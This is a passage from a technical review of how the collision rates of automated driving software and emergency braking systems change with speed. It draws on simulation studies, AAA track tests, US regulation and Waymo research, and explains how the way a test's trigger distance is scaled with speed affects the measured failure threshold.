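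In Chandra Shekar and Arab's 1,024 runs, every value of each of the five settings appeared at least once, which they report as complete coverage of the range of conditions. But the settings have 15,120 possible combinations, so the runs can cover at most 7% of them. If short distances happened to appear more often with high speeds, that would also lower the margins.

The reported results also contain errors. A summary of six scenarios lists a collision in a run where the vehicle never came closer than 30 m to the other road user. It also labels one scenario as a pedestrian crossing, while the description of the tests defines it as a car braking suddenly. The summary doesn't show a steady trend with speed either. The longest of its six times to collision, 4.26 seconds, occurred at 35 km/h, and the shortest, 2.45 seconds, at 30 km/h. The study is consistent with a higher collision rate above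 30 km/h, but offers little evidence that the software itself performed worse at those speeds.

### Asking a learned driver to go faster

Most end-to-end models set their own speed, which makes it difficult to test them across a range of speeds. Bench2Drive-Speed, a set of 48 simulated routes in CARLA, addresses this by giving the model a requested speed at every step. A speed-adherence score measures how closely the vehicle matches that speed. A separate driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

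*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to test CLAP-AD, a planner that replaces the planning part of an existing model. It predicts a path and then considers seven speeds along it, from 0 to 12 m/s (43 km/h). It scores each speed separately for the risk of a collision, of running a red light and of missing a stop sign. Among the speeds that pass all three checks, it picks the one closest to the requested speed. If none passes, it brakes.

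Three existing models followed the requested speed more closely with the new planner:

| Model | Speed adherence, before and after | Driving score, before and after | Successful routes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 54.2 → 79.4 | 18.9 → 75.2 | 2 → 20 of 48 |
| VAD | 61.6 → 75.5 | 40.2 → 90.5 | 10 → 25 of 48 |
| TFv6 | 69.6 → 82.5 | 92.6 → 88.5 | 28 → 24 of 48 |

UniAD and VAD improved so much that any harm from following the requested speed can't be seen in their results. TFv6, which already drove well, lost 4.1 points and succeeded on four fewer routes. It also drove faster relative to the surrounding traffic, which might suggest that following the requested speed made it less safe.

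The new planner may account for much of that loss. Installing it lowered TFv6's driving score by 2.4 points even on a separate set of 220 routes with no requested speed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues explain that TFv6 had learned from a rule-based driver whose speeds were already consistent, which left the new method little to improve. Requests can also specify a lower speed than the model would choose, so a higher adherence score doesn't always mean faster driving.

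In another experiment, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues came closer to isolating speed by keeping the trained model the same and changing only the rule for choosing among the speeds it rates as safe. They compared choosing the middle of these speeds with choosing the fastest on the 220 routes. The efficiency score below compares the vehicle's speed with that of nearby traffic.

| Model with the new planner | Speed chosen | Efficiency | Driving score | Successful routes |
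|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Middle | 176 | 74.3 | 108 of 220 |
| UniAD | Fastest | 253 | 69.5 | 89 of 220 |
| VAD | Middle | 179 | 75.0 | 104 of 220 |
| VAD | Fastest | 251 | 74.5 | 108 of 220 |

Both models became much faster, but only UniAD became clearly worse. Driving faster therefore seems to make some models less safe and to have very little effect on the safety of others. The size of the effect is unclear because the driving score also penalizes infractions other than collisions, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues give no collision counts for the two rules. They also don't identify which collisions were avoidable.

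The planner's definition of a safe speed may become less reliable as speed rises. For UniAD and VAD, the planner learned to score collisions over the next second. At 43 km/h, the vehicle travels 12 m in that second and needs 9.5 m to stop at the reference driver's full deceleration. This leaves 2.5 m, or about 0.2 seconds of travel, for any delay before braking. At 18 km/h, it would have 3.4 m, or nearly 0.7 seconds.

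Looking further ahead does not always improve driving. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues doubled the period to two seconds for UniAD, its driving score on ten routes fell from 75.2 to 72.3. They suggest that predictions of where other road users would be in two seconds were too noisy to help the planner choose between similar speeds. TFv6, which also uses lidar, did better with the longer period.

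### When the model itself depends on speed

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six published end-to-end models and one of their own on ordinary turns, using three simulators that reconstruct scenes from real driving recordings. The published models passed 36% of the turns on average. Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it, so a rate that counted only collisions with other vehicles would miss most of these failures.

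In one simulator, Gao and colleagues repeated each turn with the car starting 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) faster or slower, 25 m before the junction, and found no clear effect on the pass rate. But the models had corrected nearly all of the speed difference by 10 m before the junction, so this is weak evidence about the effect of entering a turn too fast.

Gao and colleagues then reran turns that models had failed, limiting the entry speed to that of a human driver. With this limit, their own model passed 5 of 17 turns it had previously failed, compared with 1 of 20 after a trivial change to the starting position. In four of the five successes, the car still left its intended lanes but stayed on the road. DrivoR, a published model, passed 1 of 7 with the limit and 1 of 8 after the trivial change. Gao and colleagues leave open whether excessive entry speed causes the failures.

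Speed can also affect whether a learned model follows instructions. DrivoR usually followed an instruction to turn only when it was already driving slowly. Gao and colleagues think this is because human drivers in its training data had slowed down before turning. To test this, they fed the model a false speed of 2 m/s on 110 turns it had missed. It then turned in 63 cases and completed the turn successfully in 33.

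Slowing the car itself to 2.5 m/s also made it turn on those 63, but it completed only 13 of the turns. On the others, it often stalled partway or swung into the kerb. A model can therefore fail at higher speed even when it has ample room to brake, because it links that speed with a particular manoeuvre. Slowing the vehicle can then prevent that failure but cause a different one.

### Stacks built for racing

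Racing stacks show that software can handle very high speeds when engineers design it for them. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini et al., 2025) describes tests of a stack that the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia uses in races between autonomous cars. In one simulation on an oval track, the stack's car starts at 270 km/h, 100 m behind a car doing 220 km/h, and tries to overtake it.

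A racing stack driving at 270 km/h and closing on another car at 50 km/h would take 7.2 seconds to close a 100 m gap. It would reach a stationary obstacle at the same distance in 1.3 seconds. At 270 km/h, a racing stack can therefore have more time to respond to another car than a city stack has at 40 km/h when someone cuts in. The racing route is also known in advance and has no pedestrians or crossing traffic.

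Lambertini and colleagues made the overtake harder by removing the satellite-positioning and optical-sensor data and delaying the remaining position estimates. With a delay of 100 ms, the car oscillated slightly but completed the overtake and stopped safely. When they increased the delay in the lidar-based position estimate to 500 ms, the stack lost track of the car's position, and the car hit the other car and left the track.

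At 270 km/h, a car travels 7.5 m in 100 ms and 38 m in 500 ms. At 50 km/h, it would travel only 7 m in 500 ms. This suggests the stack might tolerate a longer delay at lower speed, but Lambertini and colleagues varied the delay and not the speed, and they describe only one run at each delay. Their simulator also doesn't generate lidar or camera data, so the test provides little evidence about whether the stack would detect the other car in time.

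The table compares the studies by the speeds they covered and how they dealt with unavoidable collisions.

| Study | Stack | Speed range | Finding | Avoidability controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Apollo, Autoware, CARLA and LGSVL driving programs | 0–72 km/h on entry | Serious defects in all four | Yes, a safe response existed in every test |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser, LMDrive | Set for each test | Accidents and traffic violations in all four | Yes, by the same method |
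| Liu and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Autoware.Universe | 13–30 km/h | Passed 6 of 14 tasks; 165 collisions in 297 left-turn runs at 18 km/h | Yes, but some cases probably required accelerating |
| Chandra Shekar and Arab | CARLA driving program | 20–50 km/h | 127 collisions in 1,024 runs; smaller margins above 30 km/h | No |
| Aghajanzadeh and colleagues | UniAD, VAD and TFv6 with a new planner | Up to 43 km/h | Choosing the fastest "safe" speed cost UniAD 4.8 points and VAD 0.5 | No |
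| Gao and colleagues | Six published end-to-end models and their own | Starts 3.6 km/h faster or slower; capped entry speeds | No clear effect of starting speed; effect of entry speed unresolved | Partly, recorded human drives passed 88–100% of the turns |
| Lambertini and colleagues | University racing stack | 270 km/h | Safe overtake with a 100 ms delay, crash with 500 ms | Partly, the same overtake succeeded with the shorter delay |

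## Do vehicles on test tracks and public roads show the same pattern?

Production cars on test tracks show the pattern more clearly than most of the simulations do. Some stopped for a stationary car in every run at one speed and hit it in every run at the next higher speed. But these tests covered automatic emergency braking, which assists a human driver, not a full driving stack. There is less evidence on driverless vehicles, and the main figures combine all speeds.

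### Emergency braking at five speeds

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, and often radar, to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver has not done enough to avoid it. It resembles the safety shields described earlier more than the stacks they protect, because it does not plan a route or choose the car's speed.

The most detailed results come from *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), a series of track tests by AAA, the American motorists' association. The tests covered three mid-sized SUVs from 2017 or 2018 and the 2024 version of each. A human driver drove each car at a steady speed towards a soft, stationary dummy car in its lane, released the accelerator at the collision warning, and left the braking to the system.

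Each car made five runs at 12, 25 and 35 mph (19, 40 and 56 km/h). AAA then raised the speed in steps of 10 mph for cars that had avoided every collision at the previous speed. The table gives the number of runs in which each car avoided a collision.

| Car | 19 km/h | 40 km/h | 56 km/h | 72 km/h | 89 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Grand Cherokee, 2017 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
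| Nissan Rogue, 2018 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| Subaru Outback, 2018 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Jeep Grand Cherokee, 2024 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Nissan Rogue, 2024 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Subaru Outback, 2024 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Together, the older cars avoided 73% of collisions at 19 km/h, 47% at 40 km/h and 33% at 56 km/h, while the newer ones avoided all of them. No single older car declined as gradually as the group did. The Nissan went from five successes to none in one speed step, the Subaru had no collisions until 89 km/h, and the Jeep did badly throughout. Averaging cars with different thresholds produces a smooth decline even when each car fails abruptly.

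At 72 km/h, the second-highest speed, the cars avoided a collision in 15 of 20 runs, but the two weakest cars had already dropped out. If those two had taken part and hit the target every time, the cars would have avoided a collision in 15 of 30 runs. At 89 km/h, the highest speed, the drivers aborted 6 of the 12 runs because the system warned too late, braked too weakly or did nothing. The other six ended in a collision.

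A careful driver could have avoided all of these collisions. The target stood on a straight, flat track with a run-up of more than 600 m, and the reference driver needs only about 75 m to stop from 89 km/h. The test is therefore a cleaner measure of the system than a cut-in at a fixed trigger distance. But emergency braking is designed to act late, and AAA notes that carmakers try to minimize false warnings.

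### Braking too late or too gently

AAA recorded when each car began to brake, which helps explain the thresholds. To stop before the target, a car must start braking when the time to collision is at least v/(2a), the braking distance divided by the speed. This minimum grows in proportion to speed. The next table compares it with the average time to collision at which four of the cars began to brake. "Hit" means the car hit the target in every run at that speed.

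| | 19 km/h | 40 km/h | 56 km/h | 72 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed with braking at 7 m/s² | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | 1.1 s | 1.4 s |
| Nissan, 2018 | 0.8 s | 1.1 s (hit) | 1.1 s (hit) | – |
| Nissan, 2024 | 1.0 s | 1.6 s | 1.8 s | 1.8 s |
| Subaru, 2018 | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 1.9 s | 2.2 s |
| Jeep, 2024 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s | 1.2 s | 1.9 s (hit) |

The 2018 Subaru braked earlier the faster it went, but the 2018 Nissan began to brake 1.1 seconds before the target at both 40 and 56 km/h. The Nissan also braked gently, with an average deceleration before impact, calculated from its speeds and distances, of about 4 m/s² at 40 km/h and a little over 3 m/s² at 56 km/h. Its average impact speed rose from 17 km/h at the lower test speed to 41 km/h at the higher one.

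At 72 km/h, the 2024 Jeep had enough time to stop but did not brake as hard as it could. When it stopped from 56 km/h, it decelerated at an average of nearly 8 m/s². From 72 km/h, it started to brake 38 m from the target but averaged only 5.4 m/s², and hit the target at up to 8 km/h. With the braking it had shown at the lower speed, it would have stopped with almost 12 m to spare, so physical limits did not set this car's threshold.

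The 2024 Nissan did not hit the target at 56 or 72 km/h, but it stopped much closer to it at the higher speed. The gap averaged 1.6 m at 56 km/h and less than half a metre at 72 km/h, where two of the five gaps were about 5 cm. At 89 km/h, the car gave no warning and did not brake. This failure differs from braking slightly too late and may reflect a design limit, since AAA describes current systems as intended mainly for speeds of up to 50 mph (80 km/h).

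The 2024 Subaru was less predictable at 89 km/h. It began to brake 28 to 64 m from the target and hit it at 13 to 46 km/h. In four of the five runs, it had warned the driver at least 83 m from the target, which would have been just early enough for the reference driver to stop. The system could therefore still help an attentive driver at a speed where its own braking did not prevent a collision.

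Six cars and one stationary target are a small sample. Other track tests also find collisions at higher speeds, though they allow less exact comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, uses car and motorcycle targets. Its *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* reports that every model rated "poor" hit a centred motorcycle target at 50 km/h, the lowest test speed. According to the car news site Motor1, no model with the better "acceptable" rating avoided the motorcycle at 70 km/h, and some were still travelling at more than 40 km/h when they hit it.

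Those statements don't give a collision rate for all cars at each speed, because the institute bases the ratings on the same tests. The procedure also removes weak performers from the braking tests. According to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024), a car that slows too little at the lower speeds continues only in the tests of its warning system. Most of the poor-rated models dropped out in this way at 60 km/h with the car target. Comparing braking results across speeds would therefore make the higher speeds look easier than they are.

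### Speeds a system has to earn

Regulators can cap how fast an automated system may drive, or require it to function at speeds up to a set level. UN Regulation 157 caps the speed of automated lane-keeping systems. The original version, adopted in 2020, set the cap at 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised it to 130 km/h, subject to the detection ranges described earlier. The 35 km/h limit on the Shiojiri bus is a similar cap.

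A cap of this kind would make little sense for emergency braking, since the driver chooses the speed and may need help at any speed. The United States has therefore set a minimum level of performance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, explains why in its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Carmakers had volunteered in 2016 to fit low-speed emergency braking, but the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage occur in crashes above 40 km/h, speeds the agreement did not cover.

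Under the rule, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) adds that the brakes must also act at up to 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 72 km/h for a pedestrian. The system need not always prevent the crash at those speeds.

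AAA's best cars stopped at the highest test speed below the 80 km/h requirement, but not at the next speed up. The 2024 Jeep would have failed even at 72 km/h.

Carmakers originally had until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the change as settled, but the public can still comment on it. As a reason for the delay, NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 model-year cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but it gives no collision rates.

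In 2024, the same regulator had judged the technology ready, partly because many cars from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided collisions above the usual test speeds. The two assessments can both be right, because a rule for all new cars requires every model to pass, and AAA's results show how much models of the same age can differ. The dispute is partly about how quickly manufacturers can improve the weaker models. An industry association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and Harris and colleagues report that the case has been on hold since that February. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes a safety group that calls the extension an unnecessary delay.

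The voluntary agreement has achieved its narrower aim. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) sold in the United States now have emergency braking. The presence of this equipment is little indication of the maximum speed at which it works.

### Driverless cars that slow down first

A driverless car is harder to test this way because its stack decides how fast to drive. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues put a Waymo vehicle through some of the hardest track tests that European and American safety bodies had designed for driver assistance, but in many of them the intended emergency never occurred.

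One test uses a child dummy that runs into the road from behind two parked cars. The Waymo vehicle detected the dummy before it disappeared behind the cars, tracked it and slowed down in advance. In a similar test with a cyclist, the vehicle's sensors could see over, between and under the parked cars. Parked cars beside its lane or a junction ahead were alone enough to make the vehicle drop below the required speed.

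To force the emergency, the testers deleted a side road and a stop sign from the Waymo vehicle's map and covered the signs on the track. They parked more and taller vehicles in front of the dummies and blocked the view underneath. In a cut-out test they used a larger lead vehicle, and in a cut-in test they had the other car move over at a distance of 3 m instead of 7.5 m. The Waymo vehicle avoided contact in every run, with and without these changes.

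A test with no collisions can't locate a failure threshold, so it doesn't show how this stack's collision rate would change at higher speeds. Slowing down beside parked cars is part of driving well, and the changes to the map removed some of the conditions that would have made the vehicle slow down. Testing at a fixed speed measures how the stack handles an emergency, but not how often it would have prevented one by slowing down.

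Waymo's researchers treat these as separate abilities, calling the first collision avoidance and the second conflict avoidance. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) describes how the company tests the first. It collects dangerous situations that other road users cause and recreates them in simulation, using sensor data recorded on tracks and roads or generated by computer. The company judges the stack against a model of a sober human already looking at the hazard, comparing both collisions and the risk of serious injury.

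*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applied the same human model to reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. It replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous manoeuvre, first with the Waymo stack and then with the model.

| | Waymo stack | Attentive human model |
|---|---|---|
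| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The model is a demanding standard because no real driver is always attentive. Scanlon and colleagues also report that the stack did better than the model on injury risk in all 16 events. The model's injury risk was already zero in the ten crashes it prevented, so the stack could at best match it there. If it did, the stack's four remaining collisions were all ones that the model could not prevent either, and none would count as avoidable by this standard.

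The difference in prevented crashes is only two, which is too small to show that the stack is better at preventing them. Grouping the sixteen crashes by speed would leave very few in each group. The combined figures give no sign that a driverless car must do worse than a careful human in serious emergencies, but they don't show whether its advantage shrinks as speed rises. The crashes were real, but the responses were simulated, and the figures come from Waymo's own researchers.

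### Crash rates on public roads

Road data could in principle answer this question without staged events, through a comparison of a fleet's crashes per mile on city streets and on freeways. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* why outsiders usually can't make this comparison. American operators of driverless vehicles must report crashes above certain levels of severity to the federal regulator, but they don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. A company with twice as many freeway crashes as another may have driven ten times as far on freeways.

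As of December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of only one company, Waymo, that had published both crash and mileage data for its driverless fleet. Waymo breaks down its mileage by map square, each roughly a kilometre across. A square that size can contain both a freeway and the streets beside it, so location alone doesn't separate fast driving from slow. To tell them apart, researchers would need the mileage for each type of road or, better, each range of speeds.

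Even those figures would not isolate the effect of speed. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of a driverless fleet in San Francisco, which first drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved into busier areas, and the human crash rate for the places where it drove rose to over 30% above that average. The fleet's own crash rate could therefore have risen with no change in its software or speed. Freeways differ from city streets even more than these areas differ from each other, because freeways have no traffic lights or crossing traffic and normally no pedestrians.

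For human drivers, the link between speed and crashes on a given road is well established. Under a widely used rule of thumb, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed from changes in speed limits, injury crashes rise with about the square of the average speed and fatal crashes with about the fourth power. If traffic becomes 5% faster, the rule predicts about 10% more injury crashes and 22% more fatal ones.

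These curves can't serve as a benchmark for the collision rates in track tests or simulations, because they measure something else:

collisions per kilometre = dangerous events per kilometre × share of those events that end in a collision

A staged test creates the dangerous event every time, so it measures only how often the car crashes once the event occurs. Human crash statistics also reflect how often dangerous events occur and how speed affects the severity of injuries. In the United States, about one person died for every 84 million miles driven in 2024, while the 2018 Nissan hit its target in all five runs at 40 km/h. These figures don't show whether the Nissan brakes worse than a human, because almost none of those miles contained a stationary car that the driver had failed to notice.

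The frequency of dangerous events and the chance of colliding in each one can also move in opposite directions as speed rises. Suppose a driverless car meets ten dangerous events per 10,000 km in a city and collides in 2% of them, but meets two over the same distance on a freeway and collides in 6%. It would have 0.2 collisions per 10,000 km in the city and 0.12 on the freeway. Its collision rate per kilometre would be lower at the higher speed, even though it was three times as likely to collide in each dangerous event.

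## What must be held fixed when speed is varied?

When a tester raises the speed of a scenario, keeping the same gap in metres to the other car leaves less time before contact, while keeping the same time requires a larger gap. The tester has to choose which to hold fixed, and the choice can move a stack's failure threshold by tens of kilometres per hour.

### One cut-in at 30 and 60 km/h

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h and a car in the next lane, travelling at 10 km/h, cuts in at a lateral speed of 1.5 m/s. The reference driver perceives the cut-in after 0.25 seconds, when the car has moved 0.375 m sideways. With its usual delay and braking, the reference driver needs a gap of 11.4 m when the cut-in starts to slow to 10 km/h without contact. A tester who works in whole metres would set the trigger distance at 12 m.

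At 60 km/h, with the other car still doing 10 km/h, the tester has three options. The first is to keep the trigger distance at 12 m. The second is to keep the 2.2 seconds the gap would take to close at constant speed, which requires a trigger distance of 30 m. The third is to recalculate the reference driver's limit, as Tran and colleagues did for their Autoware tests. That limit is now 36.2 m, so the trigger distance becomes 37 m.

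The table compares these options for a stack whose brakes act one second after the manoeuvre begins. "Braking needed" is the constant deceleration that would slow the ego vehicle to 10 km/h before it reached the other car.

| Ego speed | What stays fixed | Trigger distance | Time until the gap closes | Braking needed | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Starting case | 12 m | 2.2 s | 2.4 m/s² | Avoids contact |
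| 60 km/h | Distance in metres | 12 m | 0.9 s | Brakes act too late | Cannot avoid contact |
| 60 km/h | Time in seconds | 30 m | 2.2 s | 6.0 m/s² | Hits the car at a closing speed of 35 km/h |
| 60 km/h | Reference driver's limit | 37 m | 2.7 s | 4.2 m/s² | Avoids contact |

Tests at a fixed hazard distance show how fast a vehicle can drive where a hazard may appear 12 m away, for example. They suit hazards whose distance depends on the surroundings, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The result can help choose a bus's top speed, but it doesn't isolate the software's effect.

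It can also change the kind of accident. In the 12 m case at 60 km/h, the ego vehicle draws level with the other car after 0.9 seconds. If both cars are 1.8 m wide and the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the other car needs 1.1 seconds to reach the ego vehicle's path. The cars then collide side to side, whereas at 30 km/h the ego vehicle would have hit the other car from behind.

A fixed time tests the stack against drivers who leave the same time margin at every speed. Even a flawless stack will collide at a high enough speed, because braking takes up a growing share of that margin. The fixed time can be either the time to collision or the following distance, which is the time the ego vehicle takes to cover the gap at its own speed. A gap of 12 m at 30 km/h is 2.2 seconds to collision here, but 1.4 seconds of following distance. At 60 km/h, the gap would be 30 m if the time to collision were kept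 the same, and 24 m if the following distance were.

Scaling to the reference driver's limit shows whether the software falls behind a careful driver as speed rises. Of the three methods, only this one lets a tester attribute a rising collision rate directly to the software. However, it doesn't make the test equally hard for every stack. The stack in the table has to brake at 2.4 m/s² at 30 km/h and 4.2 m/s² at 60 km/h, even though both cases are close to the reference driver's limit. A quicker reaction makes up for weaker brakes only at low speed, as with Autoware's gentle braking.

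If this stack can brake at 5 m/s², its failure threshold is about 35 km/h with a fixed trigger distance, 52 km/h with a fixed time and 83 km/h with the scaled distance. A published threshold therefore means little unless the tester reports how the trigger distance changed with speed.

### Test cases from the vehicle's own braking

The limit can also come from the tested vehicle. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, use this method for merging and crossing tests like those described earlier, in which the other traffic has priority. They need three functions, which the developer can supply or a tester can measure:

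- B(v) is the distance the vehicle needs to stop from speed v.
- TA(x, v) is the time it needs to cover distance x when it accelerates from speed v.
- VA(x, v) is the speed it has reached by then.

Suppose the ego vehicle is x_e metres from the point where the paths meet and has speed v_e. Waiting is safe if B(v_e) ≤ x_e. Going first is safe if the vehicle reaches the meeting point before the approaching vehicle and can then stop behind whatever is ahead:

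TA(x_e, v_e) ≤ x_a ÷ speed limit

B(VA(x_e, v_e)) ≤ x_f

Here x_a is the approaching vehicle's distance from the meeting point, and x_f is the distance from that point to the vehicle ahead. Li and colleagues assume that the approaching vehicle drives at the speed limit and that the vehicle ahead is stationary, because any other behaviour would give the ego vehicle more ways to proceed safely. The hardest fair test sets both distances at their limits. If either distance is shorter, going first is unsafe and the stack should wait.

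They also identify tests that are too easy to be informative. If the approaching vehicle is far enough away, the ego vehicle can get through at constant speed, and a stack that never detected the other vehicle would pass the test.

The earlier crossing example (10 m to cover, acceleration of 2 m/s² and a car approaching at 50 km/h) gives the limits below if the ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s².

| Ego speed at the start | Least safe distance to the approaching vehicle | Distance at which constant speed is enough | Least safe distance to the vehicle ahead |
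|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 21.3 m | 27.8 m | 6.5 m |
| 36 km/h | 12.7 m | 13.9 m | 14.0 m |

When the speed doubles, the approaching vehicle must start closer and the vehicle ahead must be further away for the test to stay equally critical. Keeping both distances fixed would make one part of the test easier and the other harder. The range of informative distances to the approaching vehicle also shrinks, from 6.5 m to 1.2 m, so a tester who varied that distance in steps of 5 m could miss the range at the higher speed.

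Test cases of this kind show whether a stack correctly estimates its own abilities, but not whether those abilities are good enough, since a vehicle with weak braking is given more room. A reference driver is better for testing the abilities themselves. The conditions above also don't apply to a cut-in, where the other vehicle enters the ego vehicle's path.

A stack may also brake differently at the same speed depending on how fast it was going when braking began. Li and colleagues measured how far Apollo and Autoware travelled while slowing from 27.5 m/s (99 km/h) to a stop, both when braking began at that speed and when it began at 30 m/s. Apollo travelled 26.0 m farther when braking began at 27.5 m/s, and Autoware travelled 22.1 m farther. Seven of the eight stacks they examined had this inconsistency.

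A reaction delay may explain much of the difference, because a vehicle that is already braking doesn't have to react again. At 27.5 m/s, a delay of 0.8 to 0.95 seconds would account for all of it. Whatever the cause, the tester has to control both the vehicle's speed at the start of a hazard and whether it is holding that speed, accelerating or already slowing down.

### Whose reactions set the limit?

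The choice of reference driver can also change the result of a sweep. UN Regulation 157 offers two models of a careful driver as guidance. One is the Japanese model used so far. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars, then brakes in proportion to the risk. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when a conflict is developing and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, ran both models through 38 real cut-ins from an American study of volunteers' everyday driving. In every case, the human driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues reconstructed the other car's path from video and replaced the human driver's braking with each model's. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

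Neither model braked like the human drivers. The Japanese model braked in 34 of the 38 events, and later than the human in 27 of those. The median difference across the 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 events, with a median difference of 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

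In all three of the Japanese model's crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model's reaction time is the same however urgent the situation is. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model is not careful enough to represent a "competent and careful" driver, while the other model seems overcautious.

The humans have a perfect record partly because the researchers kept only near-crashes. This probably matters little, because fewer than 0.5% of the 685 events they started from were crashes. They also left out events in which the driver was distracted or swerved, so the comparison covers only attentive drivers who braked. It doesn't test either model on oncoming cars or at junctions.

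A half-second difference in the reference driver's delay matters more at higher speed. In the worked cut-in, it accounts for 2.8 m at 30 km/h and 6.9 m at 60 km/h. If the delay were half a second shorter, the reference driver's limit at 60 km/h would fall from 36.2 m to 29.2 m, and the 30 m cut-in would become avoidable. A quicker reference driver can therefore cause more high-speed collisions to be counted as avoidable, which makes the software look worse as speed rises even though its driving hasn't changed.

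For cut-ins, the Japanese model is a lenient benchmark for the software. When the model avoids a collision, there is good reason to expect the stack to avoid it too. But an attentive human might avoid a collision that the model does not, particularly when the other car moves over quickly.

### The speed the ego vehicle actually has

As in the 2025 Autoware tests, the ego vehicle may still be below its set speed when the hazard begins, and the error can be large. Suppose a tester sets the speed to 60 km/h and the trigger distance to 37 m, but the ego vehicle has only reached 50 km/h when the other car moves over. The reference driver would need 27 m at that speed, so the stack has 10 m to spare. If this happens mainly at high set speeds, the sweep will hide a real rise in collisions.

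Slower driving can also improve a safety score without any better response to traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced an end-to-end planner's camera images with stored impressions of earlier drives at the same places. The planner could learn the road layout from these, but not where other vehicles currently were. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates four seconds of driving at a time, compared with 93.7 with cameras. Its sub-score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 98.3, compared with 99.0 with cameras.

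Löwens and colleagues attribute this partly to more cautious driving, since a slower vehicle has fewer encounters in four seconds. The planner also received its own initial speed and acceleration, which often showed that the recorded driver was already braking. It mainly lost progress along the route. A report therefore needs to give the vehicle's actual speed alongside its collision rate.

Starting the manoeuvre only when the ego vehicle reaches the intended speed solves most of this problem. However, the vehicle may not reach that speed if the stack slows down because it has recognized a danger, as the Waymo vehicle did beside parked cars. Discarding such runs would remove some of the stack's best driving, so the tester should count them separately.

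Closing speed is a separate variable from ego speed. In the worked cut-in, doubling the ego speed from 30 to 60 km/h raises the closing speed from 20 to 50 km/h, because the other car stays at 10 km/h. If the other car travelled at 40 km/h instead, the closing speed would remain 20 km/h and the reference driver would still need 11.4 m. A sweep that keeps the other car at 10 km/h resembles meeting slow traffic at ever higher speeds, while one that raises both cars' speeds together is closer to a lane change in faster-moving traffic. A stack could do badly in the first sweep and show no change in the second.

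A tester can separate the two effects by running one series that varies ego speed at a constant closing speed and another that varies closing speed at a constant ego speed. The first shows whether higher ego speed causes problems by itself, for example through less stable steering. The second shows how well the stack performs when it has to lose more speed.

The tester must also choose whether to hold fixed the other car's sideways speed or its angle across the lane, because both can't stay the same as its speed changes. At 10 km/h, a car moving sideways at 1.5 m/s crosses the lane at an angle of nearly 30 degrees. At 40 km/h, the same sideways speed gives an angle of about 8 degrees, which prediction software may find harder to distinguish from normal wandering within the lane.

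### Collisions per run, kilometre or hour

Whether collisions are counted per kilometre or per hour can create a trend with speed or hide one. If a vehicle has the same number of collisions per kilometre at 30 and 60 km/h, it has twice as many per hour at the higher speed. Li and colleagues put the required reliability of driving stacks at around one failure in 100 million hours. That is one failure in 3 billion km at 30 km/h and one in 6 billion km at 60 km/h, so the hourly target is twice as strict per kilometre at the higher speed.

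They object to both denominators because neither shows how many conflicts the vehicle met or how each one ended.

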